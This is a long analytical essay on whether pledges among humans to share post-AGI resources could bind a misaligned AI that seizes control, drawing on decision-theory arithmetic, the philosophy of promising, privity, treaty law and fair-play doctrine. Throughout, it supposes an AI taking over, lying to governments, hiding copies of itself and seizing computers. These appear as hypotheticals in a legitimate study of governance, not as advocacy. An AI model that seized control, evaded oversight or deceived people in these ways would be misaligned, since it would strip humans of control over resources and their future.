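# Can promises made among humans bind an AI that never agreed to them?

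## Human pledges to share the future, and an AI that takes control instead

A sharing pledge is a promise among humans, made before anyone knows who will control advanced AI, that whoever gains control will give the others a share of future resources. The signatories could be AI developers, states or ordinary citizens. The idea comes from a worry that advanced AI could give one company or country most of the world's wealth and power, leaving it little reason to bargain with anyone.

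The winner might be a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with those its makers intended, that ends up controlling most resources and answering to no signatory. Such an "AI victor" would be a non-party to the pledge, having neither made nor accepted it, personally or through an authorised representative. Determining whether the pledge could still bind it draws on the ethics of promising, the law of agreements, and decision theory (the study of rational choice).

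People have already made pledges of roughly this sort. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI firms sign a binding agreement to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous, for instance 1% of the world's economic output. Signing would cost a firm little in expectation, because it would probably never earn that much. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if stockholders approved, and executives at OpenAI have also promised the public a share of the profits. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the companies had not yet settled how their plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries. More than 1,000 people have signed *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, a public commitment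 to share gains from AI and support a universal basic income.

### Why rivals would sign before they know who wins

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the fullest case for signing long-lasting agreements early. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some good deals are possible only while the parties are uncertain, so they would be lost if humanity waited until it understood more, as many people think it should. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract while the house stands, but not after lightning has burned it down.

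In Forethought's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would fall back to 1. Both countries have logarithmic utility, which means that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. On a base-10 scale, 10,000 units has a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0, so the gamble has an average utility of 2, the same as a certain 100 units. Either country should therefore prefer any guarantee above 100 units to the gamble, and an even split would guarantee each of them 5,000.

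A smaller pledge achieves most of that gain. Suppose the two powers agree that whoever wins will give the loser 20%. Ignoring the loser's own single unit, the winner keeps 8,000 units and the loser receives 2,000. The average utility is ½ × 3.903 + ½ × 3.301 = 3.602, the same as for a guaranteed 4,000 units. The pledge raises the value of each power's prospects from 100 to 4,000 units without creating any resources, because it removes the outcome in which a power is left with almost nothing. Even a 1% pledge would raise the value to about 995 units.

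All of this depends on the powers caring about orders of magnitude. A power that valued every unit equally would rate the gamble at about 5,000 units with or without the pledge, so it would have no reason to sign. The result depends much less on the powers having equal odds. By the same formula, a favourite with a 97% chance of winning would still accept the 20% pledge, whereas in Forethought's model it would refuse an even split once its chance passed about 92%.

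Waiting, though, reduces the expected gain from a deal. Forethought measures this gain as the total resources minus the smallest guarantees that the two sides would accept. This surplus is 98% of the total at even odds, 60% at nine to one, and 9% at ninety-nine to one. Suppose that both powers stand at even odds today and that next year's news will move one of them to a 90% chance, with neither side knowing which. The surplus will drop from 98% to 60% whichever side the news favours. More generally, news that shifts the odds can only shrink the surplus on average, because rational parties with the same information cannot expect the odds to move in a particular direction, and a move towards certainty loses more surplus than an equal move away from it gains.

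Forethought also warns that people may sign away enormous resources before they are wise enough to know what they are giving up. When the Russian government handed out vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s, most recipients quickly sold theirs for trivial sums, and a few insiders ended up with much of the country's wealth. Forethought suggests capping how much anyone may commit, and adding clauses that void a deal if later judges find it was plainly foolish when the parties made it. It is also unsure whether a power on the brink of winning would honour its word, though it is "more hopeful than not".

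### When the winner signed nothing

In Forethought's arithmetic, one of the two powers always wins. If an AI is added with a one-half chance of taking control, each power is left with a one-quarter chance. The one-half is an assumption to keep the sums easy, not a forecast. If the AI wins and shares nothing, each power is left with 1 unit. If it follows the terms of the pledge, it gives up 20%, or 2,000 units, and each power gets 1,000. Under the pledge, the AI gets nothing if a human power wins.

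| Situation | Average utility for each power | Worth a certain |
|---|---|---|
| Two powers, no pledge | ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 | 100 units |
| Two powers, 20% pledge | ½ × 3.903 + ½ × 3.301 = 3.602 | 4,000 units |
| AI may win, no pledge | ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 0 = 1 | 10 units |
| AI may win, only the humans comply | ¼ × 3.903 + ¼ × 3.301 + ½ × 0 = 1.801 | about 63 units |
| AI may win, and it complies too | ¼ × 3.903 + ¼ × 3.301 + ½ × 3 = 3.301 | 2,000 units |

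The pledge is worth signing even if an AI victor would ignore it, since it still raises the value of each power's prospects from 10 units to 63. But the step from 63 to 2,000 is far larger, and it depends entirely on whether an AI that never agreed to the pledge complies with it. If q is the chance of an AI victor, its compliance multiplies that value by 1,000^q, which is about 32 when q is one half and only about 2 when q is one tenth. Whether the AI would comply is therefore a minor question only for someone who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely.

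The model also rests on the optimistic assumption that the losers survive an AI takeover with 1 unit each. If the AI left them with nothing, or left nobody alive, the logarithm would fall without limit and the calculations would break down.

The 2,000 in the table depends only on what the AI does. If an AI that takes control hands over 20% because it is fond of humans, the result is the full 2,000, even though it had no obligation to share. If it has a duty to share and ignores it, each power is left at 63. Whether the AI is obliged to share and whether it would share are therefore separate questions, and an argument that answers one may not answer the other.

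### What a promise consists of

A promise creates a duty that the person who makes it, the promisor, owes to the person who receives it, the promisee, in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) contrasts this with the duty not to harm, which everyone owes equally to everyone. People take on promissory duties voluntarily, but once they make a promise they have to keep it. These duties also do not depend on the merits of the promised act. If the two powers had settled on 15%, the winner would owe 15%, no matter how good the reasons for 20% were.

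The promisee has powers too. On many accounts, a promise binds only if the promisee accepts it, or at least does not reject it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall compares it to a gift, which nobody can force on another person. The promisee can also release the promisor. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes used this to argue that nobody can be bound to himself, because "he that can bind, can release". The legal scholar Peter Birks pictured an obligation as a rope around one person's neck, with someone else holding the other end. Sakharova (2024) criticizes that picture in *(Mis)Understanding Correlativity in Contractual Relations*. She argues that in English contract law the person owed a performance has no true power to waive it, and that each side also has a duty to accept the other's performance. Her argument is about contract law and leaves the morality of promising aside.

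In the 20% pledge, each power is both promisor and promisee. The United States promises China a fifth if it wins, China promises the same in return, and either could release the other. Some existing pledges fit this pattern less easily. The Windfall Clause has a definite promisee, since each firm would contract with a body that distributes the money. A company that announces a gift to the public without saying who will receive it leaves open who, if anyone, could hold it to its word or release it. Such an announcement looks closer to a vow or an oath, which some philosophers regard as a commitment without a promisee.

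An AI that takes control neither made nor received a promise under the two powers' pledge. The humans haven't broken their word either, because each power promised to share only if it won, and neither did. The usual wording, "the winner will share", is misleading because it sounds like a rule for whoever wins. The signatories actually exchanged two conditional promises, each about the promisor's own conduct. Anyone who thinks the pledge applies to an AI victor has to explain how those promises extend to a third agent.

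### Three senses of "bind"

People use the word "bind" to mean at least three things: placing someone under an obligation, giving someone a motive, and compelling someone by force. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated obligation from motive in "Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules", a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. In one of his examples, a gunman orders a man to hand over his money or be shot. Hart wrote that the man was obliged to hand it over, meaning that he did so to avoid something worse, but nobody would say he had an obligation to. In another, a hardened swindler has an obligation to pay his rent but feels no pressure to pay it and leaves without paying. He had the obligation even if there was never any chance of catching him.

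An AI victor would be even safer from punishment than the swindler, because nobody could punish it. If an obligation were just the likelihood of a penalty, the AI could have no obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* reports that theories of this kind did not survive Hart's criticisms, and that legal sanctions normally reinforce duties that already exist. On the account it traces to Joseph Raz, legal obligations are also categorical, meaning that they apply to people regardless of their goals. If moral obligations work the same way, whether an AI victor would gain anything by sharing does not settle whether it has a duty to share.

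Force is another way to bind someone, and it works whatever that person owes or wants, as a locked door holds a prisoner. Engineers might conceivably build an AI that is unable to withhold the 20%, and that AI would be bound by force. If no such constraint is in place once an AI has won control of most resources, the signatories have no force left to use.

### Would the reason exist without the pledge?

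A reason for an AI victor to share depends on the pledge only if it would no longer hold had nobody signed the pledge. If the reason is that people would otherwise starve, it doesn't depend on the pledge, because they would starve with or without one. That may be an excellent reason, but the pledge contributes nothing to it. If the reason is that the AI agreed to share, it does depend on the pledge, because without one there would have been nothing for the AI to agree to. Some arguments will give a mixed result, where the AI would still have a duty to share *something* without the pledge, but not specifically 20%.

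The philosopher David Enoch's work on reasons makes the test more exact. In a 2012 review for Jotwell, Brian Bix describes the three ways of giving reasons that Enoch distinguishes. One person can point out a reason another already had. A change in the facts can trigger a conditional reason, as a rise in price gives someone who already had reason to limit spending a reason to buy less. Possibly, a person can also create a new reason, as requests and promises seem to do, though Enoch suspects that these too are triggers of a special sort. A pledge that only reminded a victorious AI of what it ought to do anyway would fail the test. A pledge that triggered an existing principle would pass, but only if that principle already applied to the AI, which is much of what is disputed.

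A reason can pass the test without being an obligation. The gunman's victim has a reason to pay that would vanish without the threat, but he has no duty to pay. If a signatory arranged a reward for any AI that honoured the pledge, the AI's reason to collect it would depend on the pledge but would be purely instrumental, meaning that collecting the reward would serve goals the AI already has.

On the strictest view, only an agent's own consent can place it under a promissory duty, so an AI that takes control without ever having agreed to the pledge owes nothing under it. Others argue that the AI could be bound without consenting, by benefits it has received, by its standing as successor to the signatories, or by moral duties that need no agreement. A more sceptical view is that the AI has at most practical reasons to comply. Two further questions apply to all these views: whether decision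 theory gives a non-party reason to keep a pledge it never made, and whether humans could make the AI a party before it takes control.

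## The view that only one's own consent can create a promissory duty

Suppose the United States and China agree that Brazil will give each of them a tenth of its national income. Brazil owes them nothing, because it never promised to pay. On the strictest view of the sharing pledge, an AI victor likewise owes nothing under the pledge, because it never made that promise.

The best reason to accept this view is that, if it were false, two parties could put a third under a promissory duty by agreeing between themselves. Brazil and India could then reply by agreeing that the United States and China owe *them* a tenth. Two AI systems could agree that humans must hand over everything they own, and humans would have the same kind of duty as an AI victor supposedly has under the pledge. Anyone who thinks the humans' agreement binds the AI, but the AIs' agreement would not bind humans, has to point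 to a difference between the two, perhaps that sharing is fair and dispossession is not. That may well be right, but then the duty comes from fairness and the promise adds nothing.

### Why promises bind

Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. Some treat promising as a normative power, an ability to change what one owes by an act intended to change it. David Hume mocked the idea that people can create duties simply by willing them, comparing it to transubstantiation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, modern defenders answer him by explaining what the power is good for. Joseph Raz argues that it lets people cooperate and gives them more control over their lives. Seana Shiffrin thinks people need it to form close relationships on terms of equal respect. H. L. A. Hart, whose 1955 essay revived this approach, held that a promise creates rights and duties only for the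 parties to it.

Molina (2020), in *The Morality of Promises and Contracts*, bases the power to make binding promises on people's interest in being able to choose their obligations to one another. If that is why promises bind, the case against binding a stranger is strong, because a duty that other people imposed would defeat that interest.

In David Owens's version of this view, promises exist because people want authority over what others do. But wanting that authority doesn't confer it. In his example, a passenger who wants a lift home has no right to demand one until the driver promises it. Similarly, the losers of an AI takeover would not gain authority over the AI's resources just by wanting it.

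T. M. Scanlon explains promises without appealing to any special power. He starts from a duty not to manipulate people unfairly and derives what he calls Principle F from it. The principle applies when A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do something. A knows that B wants to be assured of this, acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to think the attempt has worked. B knows what A intends, and A knows that B knows. A must then do what B expects, unless B agrees otherwise or A has some special justification.

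China may well expect an AI victor to hand over 20%, and may even have planned around it, but the two powers raised that expectation. The AI fails the opening condition of Principle F because it did not lead China to expect the transfer, even if it knows that China does. Other philosophers in this tradition describe a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor, or to trust them, and the AI issued no invitation either. If the AI had assured governments throughout its rise that it would honour the pledge, Principle F would apply, even if the AI had been lying. But the AI's own assurances would then have created the duty, and the pledge would have supplied only the figure of 20%.

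Hume and John Rawls thought that promising depends on a useful social practice. Hume thought that a man who had never lived in society could not make a promise, even if he and another man could read each other's thoughts. In Rawls's account, the practice is the rule that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the right circumstances is to do X. He thought people must follow this rule because taking advantage of a just practice without doing one's part is unfair.

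An AI might well take part in the practice of promising before it gained control, by making deals and relying on other people's promises. It would then have to keep its own promises, as a baseball player who joins a game has to accept the umpire's calls. But the rule of promising applies only to the one who made the promise, so it wouldn't bind the AI to promises made by others. Under Rawls's idea of fairness, an AI that had accepted benefits from some wider human scheme might still have a duty to do its share in that scheme, but this would not be a duty to keep a promise.

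Margaret Gilbert, who sees a promise as a joint commitment, also requires each party to openly express that it is ready to be committed. So philosophers who agree on little else would all conclude that an AI that never agreed has no promissory obligation. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all set out to explain why people must keep their own promises, and a theory of that kind was unlikely to cover someone who made none. Lawmakers and judges are a better test, because they have often had practical reasons to extend agreements to outsiders.

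### How the law treats outsiders

Under the common law doctrine of privity, an outsider to a contract cannot enforce it, and the parties cannot impose duties on an outsider. Critics have attacked the bar on enforcement by outsiders for decades. Under that bar, if A promises B to pay C and then refuses, C cannot sue, even though the contract was meant to benefit C. The Law Commission, in *Privity of Contract* (1991), a consultation paper on the law of England and Wales, quoted one senior judge who called this "an anachronistic shortcoming" and another who called it unjust. England, New Zealand and Singapore have all now changed the bar by statute.

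Reformers who were willing to rewrite the privity doctrine kept its ban on imposing duties on third parties. In 1991 the Law Commission thought it "self-evidently desirable" that nobody should force contractual obligations on a complete stranger. The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong, in *Privity of Contract* (2005), reported that people generally regarded this part of the doctrine as "just and sensible".

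Land is a partial exception. The Hong Kong commission notes that a court may enforce a covenant, a promise that affects a piece of land, against a later owner who acquired the land knowing about the covenant. This is weak support for the claim that an AI that seizes the world's resources also takes on the sharing pledge. People can only burden what they own, and nobody yet owns most of the resources the pledge covers. The later owner's duty also depends on a system of property law that already applies to everyone, which a promise between two neighbours could not create.

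The US Supreme Court stated the general rule most bluntly in a case about a restaurant worker. Eric Baker signed a job application with Waffle House, agreeing to take any dispute to arbitration, a private alternative to the courts. Sixteen days after starting work, he had a seizure, and the company soon fired him. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, sued the company. Waffle House replied that Baker's agreement limited what the agency could seek in court. A lower court largely agreed, because federal policy strongly favours arbitration.

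The US Supreme Court, in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc* (2002), reversed that decision by six votes to three. The majority wrote, "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty." The agency had never agreed to arbitrate, and the policy in favour of arbitration could not make up for its missing consent. A defender of the sharing pledge who argues that an AI must comply because sharing would do so much good makes the same kind of argument as the lower court. The dissenting judges thought that the agency was seeking relief on Baker's behalf, and so could not do for him what he had agreed not to do for himself, but they did not claim that contracts bind nonparties.

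States follow an even stricter rule. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that an obligation arises only if the parties intend the treaty to create it and the outside state expressly accepts it in writing. Rights are easier to acquire because, under Article 36, the parties may presume that an outside state agrees to a right they offer it unless there is some sign that it doesn't.

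The International Law Commission, the body of legal experts that drafted the convention for the United Nations, explained the reasoning behind these rules in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). Its members disagreed about whether a treaty could by itself give an outside state rights, but all agreed that it could not impose obligations on one. Even when an outside state accepts a duty, they wrote, the duty rests on a second agreement between that state and the parties, not on the treaty itself. Their example was Switzerland, which had accepted one article of the Treaty of Versailles with reservations. France later argued that the article had abolished some old customs arrangements, but the international court of the day held that Switzerland was bound only by what it had accepted.

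The International Law Commission defended the rule as a protection for the independence and equality of states. Someone could object that an AI has no independence worth protecting, particularly if it was built to serve people and then turned on them. That would be a reason to care less about imposing a duty on the AI against its will, but not a reason to think it had promised anything.

### Five ways to bind someone who did not sign

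Courts sometimes hold outsiders to agreements they never signed. In *Thompson CSF, S.A. v. Evans & Sutherland Computer Corp* (1995), which lawyers usually cite as *Thomson-CSF v. American Arbitration Association*, the Second Circuit listed five ways this can happen. The facts of the case closely resemble the problem of the AI victor.

In 1986 Rediffusion, a British maker of flight simulators, agreed to buy its imaging equipment only from Evans & Sutherland, an American company, and to settle disputes by arbitration. The contract defined "Rediffusion" to include any company that controlled it. Thomson, a French company, bought Rediffusion at the end of 1993. Evans & Sutherland had warned Thomson beforehand that the contract would apply to it, and Thomson had answered that it did not consider itself bound. A sharing pledge that claimed to cover "whoever gains control" would likewise be trying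 to bind a future outsider by describing it in advance.

| Route | When it applies | What an AI would have to have done or been |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | The outsider enters a separate contract that takes in the original terms | Signed some other contract, perhaps for computing power, that included the pledge |
| Assumption | The outsider's conduct shows that it is taking on the duty | Acted as a party, for instance by sending a representative to settle disputes under the pledge |
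| Agency | A signatory signed on the outsider's behalf, with its authority | Existed at the time and authorised a signatory to sign for it |
| Veil-piercing | The outsider and a signatory are separate only on paper | Been the same body as a signatory in all but name |
| Estoppel | The outsider knowingly takes a direct benefit from the agreement | Knowingly used the pledge to its own advantage |

The court found that none of the five grounds bound Thomson. None of Thomson's own contracts incorporated the arbitration clause, and it had openly refused to assume the duty to arbitrate. The court contrasted it with a group of flight attendants who had shown that they meant to take part in an arbitration by sending a representative. Agency failed because Rediffusion had made the agreement long before Thomson bought the company. Estoppel failed because Thomson had benefited from buying Rediffusion,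 not from the contract itself. The ruling does not settle whether benefits can create duties outside contract law.

Incorporation, assumption and agency all depend on something the outsider agreed to, or appeared to agree to. An AI could meet their conditions, but only by dealing with humans in ways the AI victor, as a non-party, has not.

Veil-piercing is harder to explain on the strict view, since it doesn't depend on the outsider's agreement. Courts use it when one company dominates another so completely that the two aren't really separate, for example because they share offices and directors and mix their money. If an AI had secretly been running a company when that company signed the pledge, with the directors as a front, it would be natural to treat the company's promise as the AI's own. Or an AI might take over the United States but keep the government as a shell, so that on paper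 the United States has won. The United States would then owe China its 20%, and a court that looked behind the shell would find the AI in control.

These cases show that the strict view needs a small amendment, because a promise can bind whoever was really acting through the promisor, even if it was made in someone else's name. The amendment is narrow. Thomson owned and controlled Rediffusion and had built it into its own organisation, but the court still treated the two as separate because Rediffusion continued to operate as a distinct company. An AI that rules openly in its own right is not acting through a promisor, so the amendment does not apply to it.

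The trial judge had also found that none of the five routes applied, but had bound Thomson anyway because it had known about the contract, chosen to become Rediffusion's owner, controlled it closely and profited from the purchase. The judge thought these facts together were enough. The Second Circuit disagreed and required a full showing under at least one accepted theory. People could make a similar cumulative case against an AI victor, arguing that it knew about the pledge, was built by a signatory, benefited from human knowledge and chose to take control. They could even write into the pledge that anyone who takes control thereby accepts its terms. But Thomson knew about just such a clause when it bought Rediffusion, and the court did not treat the purchase as agreement.

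American law also has other ways to bring an outsider into an arbitration. Practical Law, a reference service for lawyers, lists assignment, waiver and third-party benefit among the state-law principles that can do this. The Supreme Court's flat statement in *Waffle House* is therefore too simple as a summary of the law, though it is accurate about what a contract can do without some further fact about the outsider.

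### Signing on an AI's behalf

A developer might try to solve the problem by signing for its AI. In law, an agent acts for a principal, who takes on the duties that the agent agrees to with the principal's authority. When a company uses an AI system to negotiate with suppliers, the company is in the principal's position and the AI is in the agent's. If the AI agrees to a price, the company has to pay it.

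A developer's promises also affect what an AI should do while it works for the developer. If the developer has pledged 20% of its profits, an AI that manages its accounts should pay out the 20%, as a human accountant should. But only the developer owes that money. An accountant who resigns and makes a fortune elsewhere owes none of it to the people her old employer promised to pay. An AI victor no longer works for anyone, so it no longer has a duty to carry out its former principal's promise. If the accountant had stolen her fortune, she would have to return it because she stole it, whether or not her employer had ever promised anything to anyone.

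The developer's signature could bind the AI itself only if the roles were reversed, with the AI as principal and the developer as its authorised agent. The AI would have to exist, be able to give authority, and give it. But a sharing pledge is most valuable while nobody knows who will win, so it would probably have to be signed before the winning AI exists. Agency failed in the *Thomson* case because of a similar problem with timing. If the AI later came into existence and approved what the developer had done in its name, its own approval would bind it, rather than the developer's signature.

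Guardianship may seem a better model, because guardians act for people who cannot yet authorize others to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the philosopher Albrecht's proposal that a parent who promises a young child a good education can also accept the promise on the child's behalf, much as a parent can receive money for the child. Perhaps a developer has a similar responsibility for the AI it creates.

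But the parent in this example accepts a benefit for the child. It is much less plausible that a parent could promise away a fifth of everything the child will earn as an adult. The sharing pledge would be a particularly bad bargain for a guardian, since the AI would give up 20% if it won and receive nothing if a human power won. The developer, acting as guardian, would also have a conflict of interest, because it would receive some of the AI's payments. A pledge that promised the AI something in return would at least look like an act of guardianship, but it is doubtful that even this pledge could bind an AI that had grown far more capable than its guardian and rejected the arrangement.

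### Duties that need no promise

The strict view rules out only promissory obligations. The EEOC owed nothing under Baker's contract, but a statute still required it to try to reach a settlement with Waffle House before suing. The Second Circuit held that the arbitration clause did not bind Thomson, but noted that Evans & Sutherland might have a separate claim against Thomson for predatory business practices.

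International law also allows for such duties. Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention, a rule that first appears in a treaty can become binding as custom on states that are not party to the treaty, as happened with the Hague Conventions on land warfare. The International Law Commission stressed that the duty then comes from the custom and not from the treaty. Under Article 43, a state that leaves a treaty keeps any duty that it would have under international law without the treaty.

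The commission also made an exception for aggressors. If other states act within the Charter of the United Nations, they may impose obligations on a state that has waged an illegal war, even if that state does not consent. An AI that seized control by force would closely resemble an aggressor. However, an aggressor's obligations come from its own wrongdoing and from other states' lawful response to it. After an AI victory, nobody would have the power to impose obligations on the AI.

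On this view, an AI victor that let people starve could be doing something terribly wrong, but the signatories could not accuse it of breaking its word.

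## Whether benefits given to a non-party can carry duties

The United States and China cannot make Brazil owe them money by agreeing that it does, but they can agree to pay Brazil. Many legal systems would then give Brazil a right to the money, even though it signed nothing. If an outsider can gain a right from an agreement between others, perhaps it can also acquire a duty along with that right. Defenders of the sharing pledge might then argue that the pledge binds an AI victor that never promised anything.

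### Claims for people who did not sign

In *Lawrence v Fox* (1859), a case before the Court of Appeals of New York, Holly owed Lawrence $300. Holly lent Fox the same amount, and Fox promised Holly that he would pay it to Lawrence. Fox didn't pay, and when Lawrence sued, Fox objected that he had promised Lawrence nothing. The majority ruled for Lawrence, on the principle that a promise made to one person for another's benefit gives that other person a right to sue. The Historical Society of the New York Courts, in *Lawrence v. Fox, 1859*, describes the opinion as the foundation of modern law on third-party beneficiaries, people outside an agreement whom the parties meant to benefit.

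Judge Comstock dissented. He thought Lawrence "had nothing to do with the promise", because Holly could have told Fox at any time to pay someone else. Two of the judges who sided with Lawrence also seem to have been uneasy about giving rights to a stranger. They treated Holly as Lawrence's agent, which meant Fox had in effect made the promise to Lawrence.

England kept the older rule until the UK Parliament passed the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*. An outsider can now enforce a term of a contract if the contract expressly allows it. An outsider can also enforce a term that purports to benefit it, unless the parties did not intend the outsider to have that right. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, but the outsider need not exist yet. Once the outsider has told the promisor that it accepts the term, or has relied on the term in a way the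 promisor knew about or should have foreseen, the parties normally need its consent to cancel the term. Under these rules, Holly could have lost the control that Comstock thought Holly had.

Suppose the two powers' pledge also promises 5% to the rest of the world. If the United States wins and a court applies these rules, Brazil has a claim against the United States. But the Act lets an outsider enforce a term only against the party that promised to perform it. If an AI wins instead, Brazil has no claim against the AI, because the AI is not a party to the pledge. Brazil also has no claim against the United States, which promised to pay only if it won.

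Brazil might add that it had relied on the pledge, perhaps by giving up its own AI programme. Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, American courts sometimes enforce a promise because someone relied on it. *Promissory Estoppel and Third Parties* (Metzger and Phillips, 1988) examines the doctrine's use by people who had relied on promises made to others. Those people also claim against whoever made the promise. The AI did nothing to encourage Brazil's reliance, so Brazil would again have a complaint only against the two powers.

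### Offering a share to AIs that lose

The argument is stronger if the AI also benefits. Suppose the powers in the earlier model, where an AI has an even chance of taking control, change the terms so that any winner gives up 20%, split equally between the two losers. The AI counts as a loser if a human power wins. The winner then keeps 8,000 units and each loser gets 1,000.

If the AI has logarithmic utility and would otherwise fall back to 1 unit, this offer is worth a great deal to it. Without the offer, its prospects are worth as much to it as getting 100 units for certain. With the offer, they are worth about 3,162 units if it plans to keep everything when it wins, and about 2,828 if it plans to share. It therefore gives up little by sharing compared with what it gains from the offer. An AI that valued every unit equally would be worse off if it took part and shared, because its prospects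 would be worth only 4,500 units, compared with about 5,000 without the offer.

The two powers also lose little from the change. If an AI victor would keep everything, the value of each power's prospects falls from 63 units to 53. If it would share, the value falls from 2,000 units to about 1,682. The powers gain from including the AI if doing so raises the chance that an AI victor shares by more than about five percentage points.

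Whether the offer would also create a duty depends on the conditions the powers can attach to it. Under Article 36(2) of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state that exercises a right under a treaty it never joined must comply with the treaty's conditions for doing so. Unlike an obligation under Article 35, these conditions apply without the state's written acceptance, but the state can avoid them by not using the right. Similarly, in English law, an outsider who enforces a term under the 1999 Act takes it subject to the rest of the contract, and may have to arbitrate if the contract requires it.

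The powers could therefore make the AI's right to a loser's share conditional on its following the same sharing rule. But the condition would apply only if the AI claimed that share, and an AI that has won has none to claim. An AI that lost would claim the share, but it would have nothing to hand over.

A defender of the pledge could reply that the AI benefited anyway, as a homeowner benefits from insurance even if the house never burns down. But the homeowner owes the premium because he bought the policy. If a stranger insured his house without asking and he never made a claim, he would owe the stranger nothing. The reply is stronger if the AI relied on the protection, for example by giving up a burdensome plan to hide copies of itself because it was counting on the 1,000 units, though this is harder to believe of an AI that later seized control.

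### Taking the benefit with the burden

English land law has a doctrine closer to what the defender needs. The Court of Appeal, in *Davies & Ors v Jones & Anor* (2009), traced its modern form to *Halsall v Brizell* (1957), a case about a housing estate in Liverpool. An 1851 deed let owners use the estate's private roads and sewers, and the owners promised to contribute to the upkeep. Some later owners refused to pay an increased contribution. The judge accepted that the promise had not passed to them with the land, so nobody could sue them on it, but held that they could not use the roads and sewers without paying their share.

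In *Rhone v Stephens* (1994), the House of Lords rejected the principle that anyone who gains from an agreement must bear all its burdens, which would have created difficulty for an AI victor. A 1960 conveyance had given a house and the adjoining cottage rights of support from each other, and had also required the owner of the house to repair a roof. A later owner of the cottage tried to make a later owner of the house carry out the repairs. Lord Templeman held that a burden must be relevant to the exercise of the right it is attached to, and the repairs were not relevant to the right of support. The owner of the house also could not, even in theory, give up the support to escape the burden.

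In *Davies*, the Court of Appeal drew three requirements from these cases. The benefit and the burden must come from the same transaction, the benefit must be conditional on the burden or reciprocal to it, and the person who takes the benefit must have had a chance to refuse it. The dispute concerned a site for a Lidl supermarket. A man named Jones had agreed to buy the land and clear it, holding back £100,000 of the price until the work was finished. He then had to deduct half the cost of the work and pay the sellers the rest. Jones transferred his rights under the contract to Lidl, which acquired the land, had the work done and kept the whole £100,000. The trial judge thought that Lidl had to bear the burden because it had taken the benefit. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because nothing in the transfer made Lidl's rights conditional on performing Jones's duties.

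A pledge that simply offered AIs a share would have the same defect as the transfer to Lidl. The powers would have to make the condition clear, and they would do better to offer something an AI could use before anyone had won, such as extra computing time. An AI that understood the terms, was free to refuse and used the computing time would meet all three requirements. Its duty to share would also depend on the pledge, since the offer would not have been made without it. However, the powers would then be very close to making a direct deal with the AI.

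Lidl's lawyer also argued that the only remedy in these cases is to withdraw the benefit. The court left the point open, but thought that a claim for unjust enrichment might sometimes succeed. The powers could cut off the computing time before the AI took control, but not afterwards. An unenforceable duty can still be a duty, as Hart's swindler shows. But if withdrawal is the only remedy, the doctrine may never create a duty to pay. It may only make payment a condition of continued use, and an AI with its own computers could stop paying.

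### The principle of fair play

Hart proposed a broader moral principle in the same 1955 essay in which he limited promissory rights to the parties. When people restrict their own liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise, he wrote, they have a right to "a similar submission" from those who have benefited. In 1964 John Rawls used this idea, under the name of fair play, to explain why citizens should obey the law. George Klosko's *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* (1987) illustrates the principle with four people who dig a well. If a fifth person wants to draw water, he should share the work, even though he never promised to.

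Robert Nozick thought the principle allowed people to impose debts on others. He imagined a neighbourhood that sets up a public-address system for entertainment, with each resident running it for one day a year. One resident has enjoyed the broadcasts but would rather not give up a day. Nozick denied that this resident has to take a turn, because otherwise any group could hand out benefits nobody had asked for and then demand something in return.

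Many philosophers responded by limiting the principle to people who accept the benefits. By 1971 Rawls himself required voluntary acceptance, and he concluded that fair play could not explain the political obligations of citizens in general. A. John Simmons gave the fullest account of acceptance. He argued that a person must either try to get the benefit and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly, understanding where it comes from and what burdens come with it. Someone who cannot avoid benefiting as he goes about his business has not accepted the benefit.

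Klosko replied that Nozick's example is persuasive only because people can easily do without broadcasts. He imagined a small territory whose neighbours plan to massacre its inhabitants. The inhabitants organize compulsory military service, and one of them prefers to carry on as usual while the others protect him. Klosko thinks this man has a duty to serve, even though he cannot refuse the protection. In his view, people can owe a contribution to a scheme they never accepted if everyone can be presumed to need its benefits, if those benefits clearly outweigh the burdens, and if the scheme distributes both fairly.

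The example is convincing, but the man in it belongs to the community that is defending itself. Klosko does not extend the duty to everyone who gains. If law and order in one community spares a neighbouring community some trouble, he treats this as a spillover and leaves the neighbours out of the scheme. He also exempts anyone who can be shown not to benefit enough. Whether an AI victor has such a duty therefore depends on what it received and from whom.

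### What the AI received

| Benefit | Would the AI have had it without the pledge? | Could the AI have refused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Its existence | Probably, since developers were already building AI | No |
| Human writings used to train it | Yes | Not during its original training |
| Computing power | Yes, apart from any that the pledge supplied | It could have refused extra capacity, but not what it needed to run |
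| Peace between the powers | Perhaps not | No |
| A promised share if it lost | No | Yes, if it knew of the offer and could decline |

Most of what made the AI powerful did not come from the pledge. The people whose writings trained it mostly wrote for their own reasons, and were not following the rules of a joint enterprise with the signatories. If the AI owes something for their work, it would owe it to them rather than to the signatories, and would owe it even if no one had signed a pledge. The developer who supplied the computing power probably did so for profit, and the AI may already have repaid the cost through its work. If the AI instead seized the computers, any duty to return them would come from the theft.

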